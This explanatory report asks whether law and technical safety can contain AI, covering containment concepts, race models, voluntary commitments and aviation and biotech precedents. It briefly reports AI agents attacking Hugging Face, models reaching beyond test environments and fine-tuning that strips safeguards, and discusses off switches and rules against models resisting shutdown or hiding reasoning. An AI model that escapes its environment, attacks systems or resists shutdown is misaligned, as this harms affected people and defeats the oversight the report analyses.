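# Can regulation contain dangerous technologies? What law and technical safety can each do, and what containing AI would take

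## What it means to contain a technology

Containing a technology means keeping its development, spread and harmful use within limits that a society has chosen, through technical, legal and social means together. At a nuclear power station, for example, a concrete shell holds in radiation, an inspector can order a shutdown, and the crew habitually reports its own mistakes. During the Cold War, "containment" was the term for American policy towards Soviet expansion, as Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* mentions.

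Most of the argument is about two means of containment, technical safety and regulation. Technical safety is engineering that makes a technology less likely to cause harm, such as testing, physical barriers or built-in limits on what a machine will do. Regulation is binding law backed by penalties: bans, licences, export controls, reporting duties, and treaties that states write into national law. Some people argue that technical safety fails unless law makes everyone use it. Others argue that law is too slow and too narrow to contain anything that spreads easily. Both claims can be true, and someone who accepts both has reason to doubt that containment is possible.

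Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Microsoft's AI division, wants to contain the technology he builds. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), he wrote that containment looks impossible but must be possible. He defined it as "an interlocking set of technical, social, and legal mechanisms constraining and controlling technology". The article is an extract from Suleyman and Bhaskar's book *The Coming Wave*, whose glossary gives a shorter definition, the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". The glossary definition is more demanding, because a country can have many mechanisms and still lack the power to close a technology down.

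Neither definition requires a technology to be completely sealed off. Suleyman reserves that for extreme cases such as rogue malware or pathogens. In other cases, he has in mind guardrails that are strong enough to stop a runaway catastrophe but not so invasive that they "invite a dystopia".

### Development, spread and harmful use

In a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, the book refers to limiting technologies "at any stage of their development or deployment". Deployment, though, covers two rather different things.

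Limits on development prevent people from creating a capability or slow them down. Examples include a ban on certain experiments and a licence that a company needs before it may build a system above a given size. Limits on spread, which policymakers call nonproliferation, are meant to keep the number of holders small once the capability exists. Limits on harmful use are meant to stop people from hurting anyone with a technology that many already have. They include criminal law, product standards and safeguards, which are technical measures that stop an AI system from giving dangerous help or taking dangerous actions.

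Whether a past attempt counts as a success depends a good deal on which of these three tasks it took on. The book's list of failures, as P2P Foundation summarises it, includes efforts to hold back the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle (a weaving device), along with the attempts of Tokugawa Japan and the Qianlong emperor's China to keep out foreign technology. Most of these were attempts to stop a technology from spreading, and none worked in the long run. Suleyman's favourite success is aviation. He told Axios that today's aircraft are "unbelievably safe" because of "an extremely strict licensing regime". That regime contained the harm aircraft do in ordinary use, but nobody contained their spread. Aviation is therefore a model for only one of the three tasks in containing AI, and arguably not the hardest.

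Suleyman has since used the same word more narrowly. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), he asked how people could "contain (secure and control)" a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are, "let alone align" it. Containment in this sense means limiting what a single AI system can do, for example by restricting which networks it can reach, requiring a person's approval for certain actions, and ensuring that its operators can switch it off. Alignment means trying to shape the system's goals so that it would not do harm even if it could. He told Bloomberg that both were "necessary prerequisites" for releasing superintelligent tools, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*.

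Containment and alignment overlap in practice. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that bars its models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The shutdown rule involves both, because a working off switch is part of containment, while training a model not to interfere with it is closer to alignment.

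Controlling one system is also not enough to control the technology. A company could contain its own model perfectly while a competitor released an equivalent one with no controls. Suleyman acknowledges that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part constantly, and that less safe systems may be able to develop faster and operate more freely. From here on, containment means control of a technology across society unless a sentence specifies the narrower sense.

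### Why regulation is essential and not enough

Governments regulate cars, planes and medicines through licences and safety rules, so the natural proposal is to do the same for AI, nationally and internationally. Suleyman agrees that such rules are "absolutely needed", but he argues that they leave gaps and names five.

Regulation leaves four gaps. First, a licensing offence does little to deter someone who already plans a mass killing. Second, accidents can happen in a laboratory that has broken no rule. Third, scientists publish their research and nobody can predict which results will matter, so a rule aimed at products may arrive after the knowledge behind them is public. Fourth, a prohibition does not give companies and investors another way to earn the "immense financial rewards" on offer.

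He ranks strategic necessity as the most important gap. Every government wants to be at the technological frontier for prestige and security, but also wants to restrain the technology because it fears what the technology could do to it. "Advantage and control point in opposing directions", he writes. His example is China, which had drafted stricter rules for recommendation algorithms and language models than any in the West. Western defence officials told him that those limits do not apply where national security is at stake, and he concludes that China runs a regulated civilian track and an unregulated military one.

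These gaps are not equally convincing. He seems to overstate the gap on accidents, since law cut accidents enormously in aviation, his own example. It could do so because engineers had learned why aircraft crash and regulators could require the remedy. So the accident gap exists mainly where nobody yet has a remedy to require. But better drafting can't close the gap created by strategic necessity, because the government that writes the rule also has a reason to break it.

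Suleyman's main legislative example, the European Union's AI Act, supports his conclusion less than he suggests. The Act, still a draft in 2023, sorted uses of AI by risk, prohibiting those with "unacceptable risk" and placing heavier duties on those with high risk. Critics attacked it both for overreaching and for being too weak. Suleyman takes this as a sign that any such law will fall short, but people quarrel over most laws, including ones that work. His remark that regulators "regulate for things they can anticipate" supports his conclusion better. It describes one half of what scholars call the pacing problem, the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than its rules.

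He also wants a layered programme of ten steps, and regulation is only part of one of them. P2P Foundation lists the steps: research on technical safety, audits, choke points that buy time, critics who build safe technology themselves, companies that combine profit with a public purpose, capable states with effective regulation, treaties, a culture of admitting failures, popular movements, and coherence among all of these. A choke point is a scarce input that has few suppliers and that anyone building the technology needs.

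### How developers make a frontier model, and why others can copy it

How well this applies to AI depends on what an AI model physically is. The dispute is mainly about frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability reached so far. Each is a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The numbers the network multiplies by are called weights. The trained model consists of these weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more.

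The weights start out random, and training adjusts them without a programmer choosing their values. A training program feeds the network a stretch of text and has it assign a probability to every possible next fragment of a word, called a token. The program compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. In later stages, developers train the network on examples of good answers and on tasks with results that a computer or a person can score. Many safeguards are added at this point, such as a tendency to refuse requests for help with making weapons. Because the behaviour comes from these adjustments and not from written instructions, developers cannot tell what a model can do by reading its weights and have to test it instead.

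Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. A common rule of thumb for the main stage is

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens).

The six comes from roughly two operations per weight to process each token (one multiplication and one addition) and roughly four more to work out the adjustments. An imaginary model that has 500 billion weights, uses all of them on every token, and trains on 30 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25, operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 30,000 chips would need about three months.

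Lawmakers like this quantity because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Private contracts have used similar limits. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, once capped how large a model Microsoft could train (Fortune, 2025). The article gives the unit as calculations per second, a common confusion. That unit measures how fast hardware runs, but a limit on training has to count total operations, or a developer could get round it by using slower machines for longer.

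Copying a model takes very little time or hardware compared with training it. At two bytes per weight, the imaginary model above fills one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a fast data-centre connection in under 15 minutes. The copy is exact, and the original stays where it was. Anyone with a copy can run it on one or two servers with suitable chips, without repeating the three months of training on 30,000 chips.

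A developer who wants to prevent this keeps the weights on guarded servers and lets customers send in requests over the internet. This lets the developer watch for misuse, cut off a user or withdraw the model. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Anyone who has the weights can also alter the model, and a modest amount of further training may be enough to remove its safeguards. Limiting the spread of AI therefore requires controlling copies of a file, whereas its development is a large, slow and expensive process.

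### Nine questions about a technology

Suleyman offers nine questions for judging how hard a technology will be to contain. The table applies them to nuclear weapons, AI, and CFCs, the refrigerant and aerosol gases that governments phased out by treaty because they damaged the ozone layer. "Easier" means the answer makes containment easier. A few cells follow Suleyman's remarks, for instance that nuclear weapons have a single purpose and that CFCs had ready substitutes, but the scores are this report's interpretation, not his.

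| Question | Nuclear weapons | CFCs | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific or general use? | Easier: one purpose | Easier: a few uses | Harder: general |
| Atoms or bits? | Easier: atoms | Easier: atoms | Harder: mostly bits |
| Are cost and complexity falling? | Easier: still high | Harder: already cheap | Harder: falling fast |
| Are safe substitutes ready? | Harder: none for deterrence | Easier: yes | Harder: only for some tasks |
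| Can a small actor do great harm? | Mixed: great harm, but it takes a state | Easier: no | Harder: increasingly |
| Does it act without human oversight? | Easier: no | Easier: no | Harder: increasingly |
| Does it give strategic advantage? | Harder: large | Easier: little | Harder: large |
| Does it favour offence or defence? | Harder: offence | Not applicable | Mixed: both |
| Are key resources scarce? | Easier: fissile material | Mixed: few producers, common ingredients | Mixed: chips for training, little for copying |

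AI is not rated "easier" on any question. But adding up the columns would be misleading, because Suleyman attaches no weights to his questions, and a single favourable answer may count for more than several unfavourable ones. Nuclear weapons, for example, do badly on strategic advantage and substitutes, yet only nine states have them. This is probably in large part because of the factor in the last row. Suleyman relied on the same factor in 2023, when he told Axios that people could keep control of AI because it runs on physical chips and fibre-optic cables. The same article contrasted his view with a survey of 213 AI experts, in which 19% were confident that humans would stay in control.

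The AI column also groups together what could be several technologies. Suleyman advises favouring narrow systems over general ones and presents Microsoft's programme in those terms. His leading example is medical diagnosis, a specialised use that should pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges". Favouring narrow systems would improve some answers in the column, provided that other developers did the same.

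### The positions in the dispute

The argument became central to public debate in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned, warning that the industry was gambling with people's lives. AI agents from OpenAI had recently attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) describes both events and the reactions of the companies' leaders.

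Supporters of licensing want governments to approve the most powerful systems before anyone builds or sells them. Suleyman took this view in 2023, telling Axios he would "rather we act too early and slow down some innovation" than delay. Supporters also argue that developers will keep voluntary pledges only until doing so becomes expensive.

Several heads of AI companies now call for coordination among developers. Suleyman wants laboratories to tell responsible third parties how capable their models are. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access and proposed common safety standards for companies in democratic countries. Herrera also reports the obstacles: finding a neutral evaluator, settling the details with regulators, and complying with American antitrust law.

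Others would restrict development itself. An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research centre at Elon University, argues that survival probably depends on countries cooperating to restrict AI "that can outthink us, until alignment technology catches up".

Some writers doubt that anyone could enforce such limits. In *AI's Wave*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs call many of its proposals naive and ask whether any nation or international body could detect and prevent dangerous development worldwide. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin cites the companies' competing incentives as a reason a slowdown may not happen.

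In his book, Suleyman favors restrictions on open release. P2P Foundation quotes his view that "complete openness will push humanity off the narrow path" and his admission that he is not always sure where the balance lies. Defenders of open weights answer that outsiders can study and repair models they can download, and that closed models concentrate power in a few firms.

Finally, some people don't believe there is a catastrophe to prevent. Herrera reported that President Trump called the doomsday scenarios exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them. Anyone who agrees will see most containment measures as burdens with little benefit.

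## Why safety measures need legal force

Suleyman complained that law leaves gaps. Technical safety leaves one too, because a safety method protects people only where somebody uses it. Suppose a laboratory works out how to stop AI models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, and publishes the method. Developers that adopt it will make their models safer, but someone who wants a weapon will use a model from a developer that hasn't.

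Some developers won't adopt safety measures, because they usually take time or reduce performance. Testing delays a release, over-cautious refusals annoy customers, and safety experiments use chips that could otherwise train the next model. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, call the cost of deploying the safer system the "safety tax". In their model, developers split their spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete.

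The developer bears this tax alone, but other people get most of the benefit. A company whose model helped start a pandemic might lose its whole business, and everyone else would lose far more. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. It is the standard explanation for why an unregulated factory pollutes more than its neighbours would like.

One developer's restraint also does little to lower the risk from the others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three competing laboratories that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. Moving faster improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the payoff for all three. When all three race, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one slows almost to a stop, the other two ease off somewhat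 and the chance falls to 57%. If a common rule slows all three to the same crawl, it falls to 6%. One laboratory slowing alone therefore reduces the risk about a quarter as much as a rule that binds everyone. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the figures are useful for comparing these cases but don't estimate the real danger.

Together, these steps support regulation, because law is the usual way to make competitors all accept a cost at the same time. The case is weaker wherever one of the steps fails. Airlines, for instance, lose passengers when their planes crash, so they would have some reason to pay for safety even without a law.

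### The race to the precipice

The best-known model of this problem comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the risk depends only on the winner's precautions.

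A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, *µ*, measures how much skill counts compared with skipping precautions. When *µ* is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top.

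Take two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Both start at the same safety level *s*. If one team trims its safety by a small amount *ε*, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting the rival win, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*.
- It would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by *ε*. With *n* teams, this costs it *ε*/*n*.

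The team stops trimming when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). With these numbers, *s* = 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Both teams therefore take half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team has a 50% chance of winning and then a 50% chance that its AI works, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both took full precautions, there would be no disaster and each team's expected payoff would be 0.5. A rule requiring full precautions would therefore make both teams better off. Neither can reach that outcome alone, because a team that starts from complete safety gains *ε* by trimming its precautions and loses only half of that. A purely selfish developer could therefore sincerely ask for regulation while cutting corners without it.

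Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when each knows all the teams' capabilities. The table applies their formulas to four cases.

| Case | Chance of disaster: nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
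| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, so the report recommends building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

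Surprisingly, teams are safest in every row when they don't know where they stand, because a team that knows can work out when cutting corners would be to its advantage. When everything is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity (up to a maximum of 1). At full enmity, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of only 0.2. A law that made laboratories reveal their progress without limiting what they did next might therefore make a close race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. The effect of openness also depends on what the teams share. In Gan's model, laboratories that immediately publish all their capability findings slow down as much as they would under a common rule, because no one can get ahead. This is an ideal case, since real publication is late and incomplete.

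The 2013 model is crude because teams choose once, the winner takes everything, and no team's payoff includes the public's losses. Results from later models are more mixed. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the number of firms exceeds a threshold, they race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. But Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that firms may also hold back too long, waiting to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense. Whether firms race or wait depends on how large the advantage of going first is.

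Evidence about how people behave in such a race is more limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a two-player game in which risky moves sped up a player's progress but increased that player's own risk. Players took more risks when they fell behind. A two-player game is very different from decision-making in a company, but if the finding carries over, the developers to worry about are those in second or third place, and a leader's good example may do little to reassure them.

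### Spending a safety gain on speed

Making safety cheaper may not remove the need for law, even if cost deters developers from investing in it. Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe tested this idea in a 2022 working paper, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* summarises. They imagine a breakthrough that makes AI systems much easier to align, and that every company and government knows about. In their scenario, the systems that companies deploy a few years later are as risky as before.

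The mechanism is called risk compensation. Better brakes lower the risk at any given speed, but they also let a driver go faster at the same risk. Drivers and cyclists usually offset only part of the safety they gain from seat belts and helmets by taking more risks. Competing companies have a stronger reason to take more risks, because doing so improves performance, which wins customers from rivals. In the model, competition can cancel the whole safety gain.

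This result depends on several assumptions, including that companies can turn additional risk into additional performance. If more performance is already prohibitively expensive, any safety improvement reduces risk. Oddly, this means small improvements help most when companies are reckless, because reckless companies are already going as fast as they can. Companies that have been holding back for safety's sake have room to speed up, so only a large improvement is sure to help there. The model also leaves out the possibility that safety research itself makes higher performance achievable, which would bring back some risk compensation even among reckless companies. In some versions, a breakthrough raises the total risk, but only if the method works equally well at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula for who wins. Modeling Cooperation calls that outcome "highly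 unlikely" in practice.

It seems more likely that faster racing erodes only part of the benefit of safety research. Gan finds this too, in a model that works differently. If laboratories kept to their old pace, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, from 25% to a doubling, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain. Safety research is still well worth doing on these numbers, but its value depends heavily on whether anything limits the race. When every laboratory spends 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe is 54% if they race and 4% under a common rule.

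### What companies did with their promises

Theoretical models can show that voluntary restraint is fragile, but finding out whether it has failed requires looking at what companies have done. AI companies have been making public safety promises since 2023, when the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from 15 of them. Apple joined in 2024. The commitments carried no penalties and included testing by outsiders, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content.

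In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 companies against 30 yes-or-no indicators, which broke down the eight commitments using their original wording. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if they found documents showing that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

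The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the commitment that matters most for limiting the spread of AI. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means that a company published no adequate evidence, so it may still have protected its weights, and companies have good reasons to keep the details of their security private. Some of them also develop few models of their own and have little to protect. Still, outsiders could not tell which companies had kept this promise, because the White House set up no way of checking, which Wang and colleagues identify as the basic flaw.

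The next round of promises, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, was more ambitious. Companies agreed to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below those levels. They also agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would do this. By late 2025, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

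Many commitments in AI companies' published safety frameworks were so vague that an outsider couldn't predict what the company would do, or determine afterwards whether it had kept its word. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks that existed against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

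This record fits the argument for law fairly well, because compliance was uneven and was hardest to confirm where the work is expensive and outsiders can't see it. It doesn't prove that binding rules would have worked better, since neither study compares these companies with similar ones that were legally bound. It is also unknown how much of the 53% the companies would have done anyway.

### Anthropic's rewrite of its own policy

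In 2026 Anthropic, a developer with a strong public commitment to safety, said that it could not hold to its standards alone. It had first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Under earlier versions it promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February and dropped that promise in its old form.

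Anthropic gives as its reason a "collective action problem", in which everyone would gain from cooperating but nobody gains from doing so alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The policy now has one list of measures the company plans to take regardless of its rivals and a more demanding list for the whole industry. The company says of the measures on the second list, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

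The two lists differ a good deal in places, such as on AI systems that could significantly help an expert team make a new kind of biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that companies across the industry make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get past the safeguards or steal the weights for this purpose. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as those it already uses for simpler weapons, extend them to more uses, and advise policymakers.

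Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it has a strong safety case. It will also hold back if all the rivals at that level have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Neither promise applies when a close rival is careless, which is the situation in the race model. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence is clear enough.

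In exchange, the new version commits Anthropic to more disclosure. The company will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review it in certain cases. If the company justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to risks that other developers create anyway, its board and an oversight trust must approve the report.

A voluntary commitment is weak if the company that made it can rewrite it when it starts to look burdensome, even if its reasons for doing so are good. Sceptics may be right that Anthropic's argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep selling, and Anthropic says the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Anthropic concludes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. It would accept private auditors in the short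 run, and it mentions national regulation as one form the arrangement could take.

### The White House Accord

That autumn, the American government responded with another set of voluntary promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord covers AI in general, not only systems that outthink people, because Trump had ordered federal agencies that same day to call AI "super intelligence".

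Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and after release, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and that keep models from hacking into systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
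3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of the above and makes sure that the company deals with the problems

The layer about outside auditors improves on the 2023 commitments, which had no monitoring mechanism. The demand for controls on hacking also addresses a problem that has occurred, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond a test environment.

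But the accord has no legal force. It creates no regulatory requirements or penalties, and leaves open whether to turn the four layers into law later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

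Gan points out two further limits. Companies don't have to publish what the auditors find, so the public is little better able to check than it was in 2023. The accord also doesn't address how fast laboratories develop, so each gains as much from speeding up as before. Making the four layers compulsory would fix the lack of penalties but not the incentive to speed up, because legal force helps only with what the law covers.

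### Reputation, insurance and liability

Amodei has long argued that competition can also push companies toward safer practices, which he calls the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When a company develops and publishes a safety technique, others can use it. A responsible practice also attracts talented people, so rivals copy the practice to avoid losing recruits. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided their choice, and that "almost without fail" those companies soon become more interested in it. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

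This is a founder's account of his own strategy, and he doesn't count the cases in which it failed. Some independent evidence supports his account. Two years after Anthropic published its first policy, twelve companies had a safety framework of some kind, although governments had asked for them at Seoul, so imitation can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety, had the six highest scores, each at least 60%. But that may be because large companies with a reputation to protect are the ones that join such bodies.

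Companies can only earn a reputation for safety from measures that outsiders can see. Most of the Seoul signatories published a framework, which is easy to see. The evidence of compliance was poorest on defences against theft, whose strength is hard for outsiders to judge. Amodei also concedes that a company using this strategy does more to raise other companies' standards when it is in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

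Liability is the legal duty to compensate people one has harmed. A developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, even if its reputation isn't at stake. It can choose its own precautions without waiting for a regulator to understand the technology. Insurance can strengthen this incentive. In the nineteenth century, American insurers of steam boilers inspected the boilers they covered, which gave factory owners a financial reason to maintain them. This worked because boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn the causes and set premiums.

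AI catastrophes would be much harder to handle through liability and insurance. Insurers have no history of losses to calculate premiums from. Victims might struggle to prove which model an attacker had used, or that the attack would have failed without it. And a company can't lose more than everything it owns, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, a worse one costs it nothing extra. The nuclear industry had a similar problem early on, when private insurers wouldn't offer enough cover for a major reactor accident. In 1957 the United States Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the operators' liability and put public money behind the insurance. Nuclear safety in the United States has relied on licences and inspectors as well as the threat of lawsuits.

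Even liability that worked perfectly might leave much of the race in place. Gan doesn't mention liability but examines a similar case, in which each of three laboratories takes full account of the danger its research creates for all of them. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%, a larger drop than a single laboratory's restraint achieves, but a common rule lowers it to 6%. The remaining difference comes from the commercial prize, which each laboratory can still win by arriving early. Averaged over the two possible orders of removing the causes, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap between racing and a common rule. That share depends on the assumptions, and falls to 44% if the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%. Gan also counts only the laboratories' own losses, so a court that made them pay for the public's losses too would slow them further, at least up to the amount they could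 pay.

Amodei now wants legislation on top of these pressures. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. By November he was asking for limits on speed as well. He still defends the race to the top, but writes that "everything is happening faster" and that developers need to slow down enough to steer safely. Liability addresses neither concern well. Unlike a lawsuit, a mandatory test can come before the harm. A company that slows down for fear of lawsuits also can't be sure that its rivals will do the same, especially rivals with less to lose or in countries where the victims can't sue.

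His company could gain from such rules, since a large developer can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a small one, although Anthropic's policy advises sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. But the race model also predicts an interest in regulation from a developer that would like to be careful and would lose too much by doing so alone.

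## What law cannot supply: a safety method that does not yet exist

A law that binds every developer can stop careless rivals from overtaking careful ones, but somebody still has to know what careful work involves. A parliament can require seat belts because engineers have designed them. An order for hospitals to cure Alzheimer's disease by next year would fail because nobody knows how to cure it.

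Law can speed up the search for a method, though. In 1970 the United States Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants in car exhaust by about 90% within roughly five years, before carmakers knew how to do it. Most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year, although the government postponed the full limits several times. Such rules are called technology-forcing. This one could work because exhaust emissions are measurable, so Congress could set a target without knowing how carmakers would meet it. Whether a similar law could work for AI depends on whether there is something to measure.

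### What a safety standard consists of

A working safety standard needs a measurable property, an accepted test and a pass mark, and aircraft certification has all three. Under American rules for large airliners, any catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single fault. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, gives numerical values for the rules' terms.

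| Severity of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion |

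The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flying hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, so they wanted such faults to cause less than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed that there were at most 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure and gave each an equal share of that limit, or 10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flying hour. It was a rough guess, and the FAA keeps it because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe.

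No manufacturer can confirm the figure by test flights, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate it from the known failure rates of parts. If two controls each fail about once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10^-5 × 10^-5, or one in ten billion, provided the failures are independent. Engineers therefore also look for a shared cause, such as a fire, that could disable both.

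Software fits this scheme less well. The FAA accepts that exhaustively testing a complex system may be impossible, so it relies on a disciplined development process, which has to be stricter where a failure would do more harm. It also warns that a low estimated probability of failure isn't enough if experience suggests the failure can happen.

Much of this knowledge came from accidents. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the binding rule behind the new guidance, tightened criteria from 1970. It did so partly because of aircraft accidents involving hidden faults, which nobody notices until something else fails too. Few people would want to learn this way from a technology whose first serious accident might kill millions.

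### Recombinant DNA

Biologists in the 1970s wrote a standard without any accidents to learn from. They had learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, usually *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some worried that this technique, called recombinant DNA, could spread antibiotic resistance or put cancer-causing genes into harmless bacteria.

*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how Paul Berg of Stanford University and several colleagues published an open letter asking scientists to pause such research voluntarily, and most did. In February 1975 a larger group, nearly all of them life scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They recommended extending the pause and proposed a way of assessing risks and containing experiments. In June 1976 their proposals became the basis for guidelines from the National Institutes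 of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

The guidelines combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment, which had four levels, kept the bacteria inside the laboratory:

- P1 meant ordinary good practice at an open bench.
- P2 added restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that threw up a lot of fine droplets.
- P3 added a laboratory with air flowing inwards, so that droplets would not drift out.
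- P4 meant an isolated unit with airlocks, sealed cabinets and sterilised waste, like those that military laboratories had built for the most dangerous germs.

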